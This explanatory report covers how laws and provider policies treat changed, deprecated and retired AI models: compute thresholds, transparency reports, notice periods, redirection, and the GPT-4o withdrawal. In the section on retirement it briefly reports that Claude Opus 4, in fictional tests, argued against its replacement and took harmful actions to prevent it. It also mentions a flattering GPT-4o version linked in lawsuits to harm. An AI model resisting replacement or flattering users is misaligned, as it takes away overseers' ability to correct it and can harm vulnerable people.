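With a *zero-knowledge proof*, outsiders don't have to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. A similar proof can show that settings stayed within declared limits.

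An auditor still has to confirm that the commitment matches the model that was evaluated, and a proof about the main model wouldn't cover a separate classifier that blanks the answer afterwards. Researchers are still working on these methods, and the provider has to do extra computation for every proof.

All three methods need the provider's cooperation, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation mainly for regulation, where companies have an incentive to cooperate. They suggest black-box tests for researchers who only need to know whether a model has probably changed since the original experiment.

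## When does the law treat a changed model as a new one?

A provider that loosens a classifier can keep its old safety evaluation unless a rule requires a new one. Several laws now contain such rules, but they differ on what to compare and rarely specify how large a change must be to require a new evaluation.

The table includes two rules from outside frontier AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that works as a medical device, and the EU's Digital Content Directive protects consumers who use digital services.

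| Rule | Criterion of sameness | Who decides first | What follows from a finding of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Function: compliance and intended purpose | The company making the change | A new conformity assessment |
| EU guidelines, changes by the original provider | Lineage | The provider | Separate documents and risk assessment for the new model |
| EU guidelines, changes by another company | Training compute | The company making the change | That company takes on a provider's duties |
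| EU Code of Practice | Risk | The provider | An updated safety report |
| California's SB 53 | Set by the developer | The developer | A new transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Set by the developer, unless the state makes a rule | The developer | A new transparency report |
| FDA change control plans | Function, within an approved range | The FDA, in advance | Possibly a new application |
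| Digital Content Directive | Function, for the consumer | The trader | Notice, and sometimes a right to leave |

### Systems and models under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models inside them separately. For systems, it defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

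Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. If the company rewrites the system prompt and the rankings become less accurate, that could be a substantial modification even though the weights are the same. The company would then need a new conformity assessment. If an employer using the software made the change instead, the employer could become the software's legal provider. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act does not treat changes that the provider set out in the original assessment as substantial modifications.

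The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two answers, depending on who makes the change.

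A model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and most general stage of training. Anything the original provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because providers distil, quantize and merge models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

Under this rule, the ten releases behind `deepseek-chat` might count as only two models. V3 was a new generation, presumably with its own pre-training run, and the later V3 releases would count as the same model if they all descend from that run. The rule has no exception for large improvements, such as those DeepSeek reported for some of these releases. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o would also count as the same model as the one it replaced.

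The provider still has duties when a changed model legally counts as the same one. It must keep the model's documentation up to date for regulators and for companies that build the model into their products. If the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. A developer could therefore receive new documentation for a model that is legally unchanged. However, a duty to update documents is weaker than a promise to give notice before a change.

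The lineage rule may also help providers delay compliance. Under the Act, providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance. Read literally, the guidelines would let a provider claim the 2027 deadline for a heavily retrained version released in 2026, because it would still be the same model. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

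### The one-third rule in numbers

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, measured in arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this threshold never applies to the original provider.

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

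Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. Four changes by another company would compare as follows:

| Change | Added training compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | 0 | 0% |
| A separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens | 0 for the main model, or 4.8 × 10²⁰ if the classifier counts | 0%, or 0.0016% |
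| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.004% |
| Further training on 9 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 36% |

A new system prompt can never reach the threshold, however much it changes the model's answers, because writing one involves no training. Adding a classifier doesn't train the main model either. Fine-tuning would reach the threshold only if it used more than 8.3 trillion tokens, about 8,300 times as many as in the table.

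If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that lowers the limit from 8.3 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion, so a company could become a provider because the original developer kept that compute figure secret.

The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is only a proxy for this, and the Commission calls its one-third compute figure "indicative", so a small but dangerous modification could still count. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the test itself and reassures companies that most fine-tuning falls below it.

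The Commission has sensible reasons for using compute. Companies can estimate it without first agreeing on a set of tests, and a relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission also expects a modification that reaches the threshold to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It accepts that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

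Even so, compute is a poor measure of harm. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning can make a model's answers clearly worse. The threshold could also miss a series of changes. If three companies in turn each added training equal to 30% of the original, none would cross the one-third threshold, although together they would have added 90%.

When a company crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data have to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the European Commission and assess the risk. It may also be unclear who made the modification, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API and the provider still controls the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights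 an important factor in deciding who did.

### Updating a safety report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, it requires a safety report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. If the reason is a deliberate change, the provider must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change.

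OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows the Code, gives three examples of when it might update a report:

- further training materially changes what the model can do;
- a new use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

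The Code's risk criterion can cover changes that the compute threshold doesn't. In the earlier example, a looser classifier raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 6% without further training of the main model. If the safety report had relied on the 2% figure, the provider would probably have to update the report before loosening the classifier.

The result still depends on what "materially" means, and the provider is the first to judge that. The report goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, so customers may never see it. If a change ruins a product without increasing systemic risk, as the one that blanked the clinic's letters did, the provider would not have to update the report.

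### "Substantially modified" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so more training can bring a model under the law. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt, but a further 3 × 10²⁵ would raise its total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

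A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can publish all this in a system card.

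SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its SB 53 framework, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The examples above apply to models covered by the EU Act. The framework also describes lighter evaluations that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or when a model's risk may have materially changed. These evaluations can show whether a report needs updating. OpenAI could argue that these passages explain what counts as "substantially modified" under SB 53, but they don't make clear which updates would require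 a new California report.

SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether a change outside the weights can modify a "model". The law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to produce outputs from its input. A regulator could argue that such a system includes its prompts and classifiers. A developer could reply that a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set, which describes the weights better than the software around them. The developer could add that both of the law's examples of material modifications are forms of training. On the developer's reading, the increase from 2% to 6% would not require a report, whatever threshold the framework set.

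Developers set the test themselves, but large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. A vague framework is still hard to enforce, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report.

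That dispute was not about whether a model had been substantially modified, but a vague test for modifications could lead to the same kind of argument. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish any "material modification" to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that phrase either. A developer could therefore argue that a new interpretation of its test only clarifies the framework and doesn't modify it.

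### New York can write a rule

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, before it took effect. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold, leaves the same phrase "substantially modified" undefined, and also requires large developers to explain when a modified model needs a new report. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

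New York's framework requirement is slightly stricter because developers must describe their approach "in detail". The larger difference is that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to define "substantially modified" or require developers to state a measurable test. Until it does, the developer is the first to decide whether a model has been substantially modified, as in California.

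The amendment also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A large developer could easily afford these fines, so it may care more about the threat of a public finding than about the money.

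EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on November 17, and that large developers must register with the state by January 1. Customers can't sue a developer under the Act, so a business whose product breaks after an unreported change would have to rely on its contract or another law.

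### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a more precise method. The maker of a medical device must normally submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in the plan without applying again.

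The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks.

Suppose a company makes software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided each version catches at least 90% of 200 known strokes and clears at least 85% of 400 healthy scans. A version that catches 184 strokes and clears 352 healthy scans scores 92% and 88%, so the company can release it. If the next version catches only 178 strokes, it scores 89% and the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the software from adults to children would also fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

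The criterion here is function. The FDA decides in advance which differences are acceptable and how the company must test them, so it does not need to decide whether a retrained version, which always has different weights, is "the same model".

US law also guards against the gradual decline, or "bio-creep", described earlier. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan, so they can't start from an updated version that is slightly worse.

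The method works best when one company controls the changes. The maker of the stroke software decides when to retrain it and can hold back a version that fails the test. A company that built a device on a hosted language model could plan its own prompt changes, but not the provider's unannounced classifier updates. It would need a promise from the provider, its own copy of the weights, or a way to stop using the model when the model's behaviour changed.

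General-purpose models also have far more uses than a stroke detector. A frontier developer could write a change control plan for biological risk or cybersecurity, with fixed tests and limits for each, but no regulator could approve a complete list of the functions that matter to customers. The FDA's approach therefore suits safety evaluations better than it suits a general guarantee of unchanged behaviour.

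### A consumer's right to leave

The Digital Content Directive, which EU countries have applied through national laws since 2022, addresses the service a customer receives. Article 19 covers digital services supplied over a period of time, such as a chatbot subscription. It can also cover services provided in exchange for personal data instead of money.

A trader must keep the service to the standard the contract and the law require, which includes fixing faults. It can make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader clearly informs the consumer. A trader that updates a consumer chatbot without telling users could therefore break the law even if the update improved the answers.

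If the change has more than a minor negative effect on the consumer's access or use, the trader must give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. For example, a provider might replace a chatbot's voice model with one that speaks Portuguese badly. A subscriber who uses the chatbot to practise Portuguese conversation would still have a complaint even if the provider had kept the same weights for its text model and improved its average benchmark score.

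The trader first judges whether the effect is minor, but a consumer can dispute that judgment and a court can decide. The court would apply an objective test based on the nature and purpose of the service and what is normal for services of that type, so a subscriber's attachment to a chatbot's old personality might not be enough. It is also unclear how a court would treat a change that most subscribers liked but that ruined the service for a few.

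Article 19 also gives traders a reason to offer something close to version pinning. The right to leave doesn't apply if the trader lets the consumer keep the service without the change, at no extra cost and in the condition the contract requires. A chatbot provider could therefore avoid such cancellations by keeping the old model in its menu.

The Directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. It covers the Portuguese learner, but not the clinic or a developer who builds a business on an API. The customers most likely to test a model carefully and depend on a fixed version therefore have to rely on their contracts.

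### Broad terms against thresholds

The wording of these laws is partly deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 calls the bill's approach "light-touch" and says that it sets no particular standards for safety plans but asks developers to explain theirs. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues for standards that can change as the industry learns and warns against locking in technical methods that may not make sense later. It also wants federal law to require updated system cards when models are "substantially modified", but does not define the phrase.

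A legislature in 2022 could not have written a sensible threshold for reasoning effort, because the setting hardly existed. A fixed number would also give developers a reason to keep each update just below it, and those small updates could add up unless the law measured them against a fixed baseline.

Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with clear behavioural thresholds, so nobody can tell in advance when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. They add that the EU's compute threshold misses many changes to deployed systems, and they propose numerical behavioural triggers instead. They wrongly describe the compute threshold as guidance on Article 25 of the AI Act, though this doesn't weaken their main objection. Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, whereas the EU guidelines use the threshold to identify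 providers of general-purpose models.

The objection is strongest against California's law. Broad terms can work when someone outside the company applies them, as courts do with "minor" effects under the Digital Content Directive. In California, the regulated company writes the test, applies it first, and holds most of the evidence about how much its model has changed. The attorney general can still sue, but would have trouble proving that a developer violated a test it never stated clearly.

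This objection applies less to the EU's Code, because the provider has to explain in advance why it considers a risk acceptable, and the AI Office can later compare the changed model with that explanation. The Code itself sets no limit, but the comparison would be much easier if the explanation included a number, such as the 2% rate of harmful answers.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some definitions every year from January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. The review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "substantially modified". The department has asked the public for input on those three terms.

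Legislators could require each developer to publish its own test, instead of relying on a vague phrase or setting one number for the whole industry. Each developer would have to include the prompts or risk measures it uses, the baseline and the size of change that triggers a report. Developers could revise their tests as models change, and outsiders could see when a developer had made its test easier to pass. New York's office may already have the power to require this.

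## What do deprecation commitments promise to keep?

None of these laws requires a provider to keep selling a model for a minimum time, so customers rely on deprecation commitments. Most large providers promise to warn customers before access ends, some promise to keep a model available for a stated time, and Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells.

### How much warning customers get

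The terms below for Google Cloud and Microsoft date from May 2026, and the others are more recent.

| Company | Minimum notice for a general model | Shorter notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for specialized variants, perhaps two weeks for previews, and less for safety reasons |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The promise covers only publicly released models |
| Google Cloud | No fixed period | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out |
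| Microsoft | 60 days | 30 days for previews, and less for security or compliance problems |
| Amazon Bedrock | Six months for most models | 45 days for some newer models |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists past retirements, so customers can compare the notice Anthropic promises with the notice it has given. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025. All six announcements since December 2025 gave 60 to 62 days, so customers should now plan for the minimum. Anthropic also gives each current model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch, but labels these dates "tentative".

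OpenAI promises the longest notice, six months for general-purpose models, but it recently gave less. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would leave the API on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is only three months' notice and that OpenAI gave no reason. Three months would be enough for specialized variants, but these were general-purpose models.

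Microsoft's 60 days matter less than they seem to, because Microsoft tells customers each general model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, since a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one available.

On the Gemini API, notice has ranged from more than three months to none. Google announced the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days ahead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until December 31. On October 8, 56 days after the release, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning.

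Amazon's Bedrock has a six-month rule for models launched before September 7, 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* attaches conditions. After three months, the model's developer can raise the price. Existing customers may also lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days, so a company that runs one report a month could be cut off long before the official date. Some listed dates don't fit the rule. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life on November 13, only 34 days after Amazon classified it as a legacy model there.

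For models launched since then, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers readers to each model's page for the notice period. But OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance, apply to GPT-6.1 Sol even on Bedrock.

### One model, several end dates

A retirement date applies to one identifier at one host, and the same weights may remain available elsewhere. Claude 3 Haiku left Anthropic's API on April 20, 2026, but stayed on Bedrock until September 10 in the main regions and until November 27 in Canada.

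| Model | Developer's own API | Another service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | Bedrock: September 10 to November 27, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | Bedrock: April 8, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 22, 2027 | GitHub Copilot: September 1, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | October 23, 2026 | Azure, standard deployments: March 31, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | January 14, 2027 | Azure, standard deployments: March 31, 2026 |

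Other services can also stop offering a model before its developer does. GitHub (2026) gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, about a month's notice that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5 almost five months before Anthropic's own date. GitHub also planned to keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans, so access to that model would depend on how a customer paid.

A model's retirement date can depend on the specific service as well as the cloud company. Anthropic's dates apply to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, but not to Bedrock, which Amazon runs. Google's documentation also differs by service. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found an October 2026 retirement date in Google's cloud documentation but no shutdown date in its Gemini API documentation.

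A replacement may also be unavailable where the customer needs it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that the app's data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended successors seemed to run only in global, US and EU locations. Longer notice would help this developer only if Google used the time to offer a successor in Canada.

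Customers also need to know which identifiers a notice covers. OpenAI's January list contains only dated snapshots, but many plugins use bare names such as `gpt-4o-mini`. Digital Matters advises readers to assume that those names will stop working too. Anthropic's notice for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearer because it says the retirement includes the undated `claude-opus-4-5`.

### What happens to a retired name

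A request to a retired model usually fails. Anthropic's API returns a 404 error, and Azure returns the code "410 Gone". Google has begun to send many such requests to a newer model instead.

Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, confirms the widely reported redirection of Gemini 2.5 requests to newer models. On September 18, 2026, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It gave that notice on November 2. From December 1, requests to `gemini-2.5-flash` went to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and requests to `gemini-2.5-pro` went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the new models' prices. Google had presented `gemini-2.5-flash` as a stable version, but the name now works like an alias for a model from a later generation.

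Software may no longer work for customers who took no action. The new models don't accept some older settings, including those for sampling, and Google lists "breaking API changes". Prices can also change. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on January 1, 2027, so a customer who still sends requests to `gemini-2.5-pro` will face a price rise on a model they never chose.

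A task can cost more on a replacement model even if the price per token stays the same. From December 15, requests to Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same rates but may use more thinking tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, a task that took 5,000 tokens on Argon and 8,000 on Carbon would cost 16 cents instead of 10.

One of Google's redirections kept much more of what customers needed. In November, Google replaced the preview of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. Google said the new version used the same request format, price and embedding space, so customers didn't have to reprocess their stored documents.

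Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models, uses redirection to meet its own notice periods. Its *AI models maintenance policy* promises 30 or 90 days' notice. If a developer gives only two weeks' notice before retiring a model, Databricks redirects requests to a similar model for roughly the remaining two weeks of the 30-day period, after which requests for the old model fail. It does this only if the replacement has the same price and is backwards compatible. In 2026, it redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro from March 26 to June 7.

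Whether this keeps the promise depends on what counts as the same model. The name works for 30 days, but the original weights are available for only 14. Customers need a notice period mainly to test the old and new models side by side, which they can't do once the old model is gone. Redirection is a useful grace period because it gives them time to change their code before requests fail, and Databricks is open about what it does. But the time when requests are redirected shouldn't count towards the promised notice.

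A provider could make redirection safer by asking customers to opt in and naming the substitute in every reply, as Anthropic does for fallback. Without those safeguards, an error is better than redirection for anyone who needs to know which model produced an answer. Azure customers can already choose to get an error through their upgrade policy.

### Fine-tuned models

A business that fine-tunes a hosted model pays to create unique weights, but the provider holds them. When OpenAI retires a base model, its fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions would end along with the seventeen listed identifiers, and OpenAI has announced the same for the January 2027 shutdown.

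These customers will also have trouble building a replacement. OpenAI is ending new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on December 15, 2026, about three weeks earlier than it first announced. A business that saved its training examples could use them to fine-tune another company's model or an open one. The new model would have different weights and a different lineage, so the business would have to repeat all its tests.

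Microsoft keeps fine-tuned models running longer than OpenAI does, and can do so after retiring the base model. In May 2026 it listed October 1, 2027, as the last day for running fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot. That is more than eight months after OpenAI's date, and a year and a half after Azure retired the base model from standard deployments.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

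The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was in practice a withdrawal without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check the nationality of API users, so it disabled the model for everyone.

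The return on July 1 covered only Anthropic's own platforms, so customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice applies to retirement, so suspending Fable 5 didn't break it. Anthropic lists the model as active, with no retirement before June 9, 2027. A company can't promise to delay complying with a lawful order, but it could promise to tell customers about a suspension immediately and recommend a substitute. Customers who can't tolerate an outage need a second model they have already tested, whatever notice period their provider offers.

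### What Anthropic has promised to preserve

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models with significant internal use. Anthropic hopes to make old models available again one day, but it hasn't promised to.

A provider can afford to store every model because storing a model costs much less than running it for users. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But to answer requests promptly, the provider has to hold all 2 terabytes in the memory of at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each, even when few people are using the model. Anthropic estimates that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

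Anthropic also interviews each model it deprecates about its development and use, records any preferences about future models, and stores a report with the weights. It doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

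Anthropic conducts the interviews partly because it is uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally, a possibility it calls speculative. It also warns that the interview setting can bias the answers. An unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, so one interview is a very small sample.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but has kept it available rather than only storing it. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it in Claude's apps, and developers and researchers can apply to use it through the API. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for its essays, which staff review but don't edit.

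Anthropic's deprecations page defines a retired model as one that is "no longer available for use". Opus 3 is retired but still available, though API customers now need permission to use it. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for other models.

### Could a stored model come back unchanged?

A weights file is enough to preserve a model under the weights criterion, but people used it as part of a larger configuration. To restore that configuration faithfully, a provider would need to have kept:

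- the weights, the software that cuts text into tokens, and the template that joins instructions to the user's text
- the system prompts, safety classifiers and routing rules in use on a particular date
- the serving software, numerical precision and default settings, with a record of the chips
- answers to a fixed set of prompts, collected several times before retirement

The provider would need the saved answers to check whether the restored model differed by more than the old noise floor. Without them, it could prove only that the file was intact. Anthropic's published commitment covers the weights and the interview report. The company may keep the other parts too, but it hasn't promised to.

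Some parts would be hard to keep running. Old chips wear out, and newer ones may round numbers differently. The API around a model also changes. Anthropic's October 21, 2026 API version no longer accepts a temperature setting for any model, although customers can still set it for older models by staying on an earlier API version.

A provider might also have good reasons not to restore everything. It would probably put current safety classifiers around a model from 2024, which would make the service safer but less like the original. That could ruin an experiment for a researcher studying the old model's refusals, but it might not matter to someone who misses the model's conversational style.

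### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. It restored the model only for paying users. Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

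On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had used feedback from GPT-4o users to improve the personality and creative abilities of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage understates the demand. If it refers to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so most ChatGPT users could not choose it, and the share among those who could must have been higher.

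The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and listed the short notice among OpenAI's broken promises. OpenAI hadn't promised a specific number of days for the app, and its six-month policy covered only the API. Still, 15 days hardly seems like plenty of notice after the protests of the previous August.

OpenAI's announcement said there were no changes to the API "at this time", but that did little to help many of these users. The closest API match for the model in ChatGPT was `chatgpt-4o-latest`. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI had already given customers about three months' notice that API access to it would end on February 16. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected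 that the dated snapshots didn't reproduce that model's tuning or behaviour.

These users had become attached to an alias, not to the snapshots that OpenAI kept. OpenAI had changed the weights behind the alias several times, including when it briefly released the flattering version. A user who wanted "GPT-4o" back might have meant the version from January 2025, the one from that summer, or whatever stayed recognizable through the updates.

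OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations continued with a successor after the retirement. On the thread view described earlier, a conversation partner can survive a change of weights, so users who continued those conversations might have kept the same partner. But one person in the forum thread, who described GPT-4o as a best friend, wrote of the newer versions that "they are not them". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found others trying to recreate the model for themselves.

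The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights under a suitable licence, without its training data or methods. Others asked OpenAI to at least keep the weights. Either request would have to specify a version, because the snapshot that OpenAI shut off on October 23 was the original from May 2024, an older version than the one ChatGPT users lost in 2026.

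### Should providers keep old models running?

The main argument for retiring old models is that they take up scarce chips. Google cited capacity as its reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5 in September 2026, and Anthropic gives the same reason for retiring models in general. Each additional model also needs its own tests, repairs and safeguards, which take staff time even if few customers use it.

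Safety is sometimes a stronger reason to retire a model. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) summarizes eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents GPT-4o's retirement as a response to these harms, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, so the connection is uncertain. If the allegations are right, continued access could harm more people. Sudden removal could also distress people who depend on the model, which is a reason to give them more than 15 days' notice and some support.

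Retiring a model carries safety risks. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it took harmful actions when the scenario left no acceptable way to prevent the replacement. Anthropic therefore treats a less threatening retirement process as a small safety measure as well as a benefit to users. Retirement also takes away researchers' chance to compare old models with new ones.

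Publishing the weights would solve the access problem for anyone with enough computing power. But OpenAI couldn't take them back, and users could run the model without the company's classifiers. That is a serious objection for a model accused of contributing to suicides.

Much of the research could go ahead without a public release or a permanent service. A provider could load a retired snapshot for one week every three months and process requests that researchers had submitted in advance, leaving the chips free the rest of the time. This would not help the clinic, which writes letters every day, or someone who wants to talk to the model every evening. They need continued access, which no major provider currently promises indefinitely.

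## How could a contract define change by behaviour?

Business customers who want a stronger promise than the ones in a provider's published policies have to get it from their contract. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud mostly leave the provider free to change the service, and they don't state how much a model's behaviour can change before the customer gets a remedy. A customer with enough bargaining power could negotiate a clause that sets this limit.

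### What the standard terms give a customer

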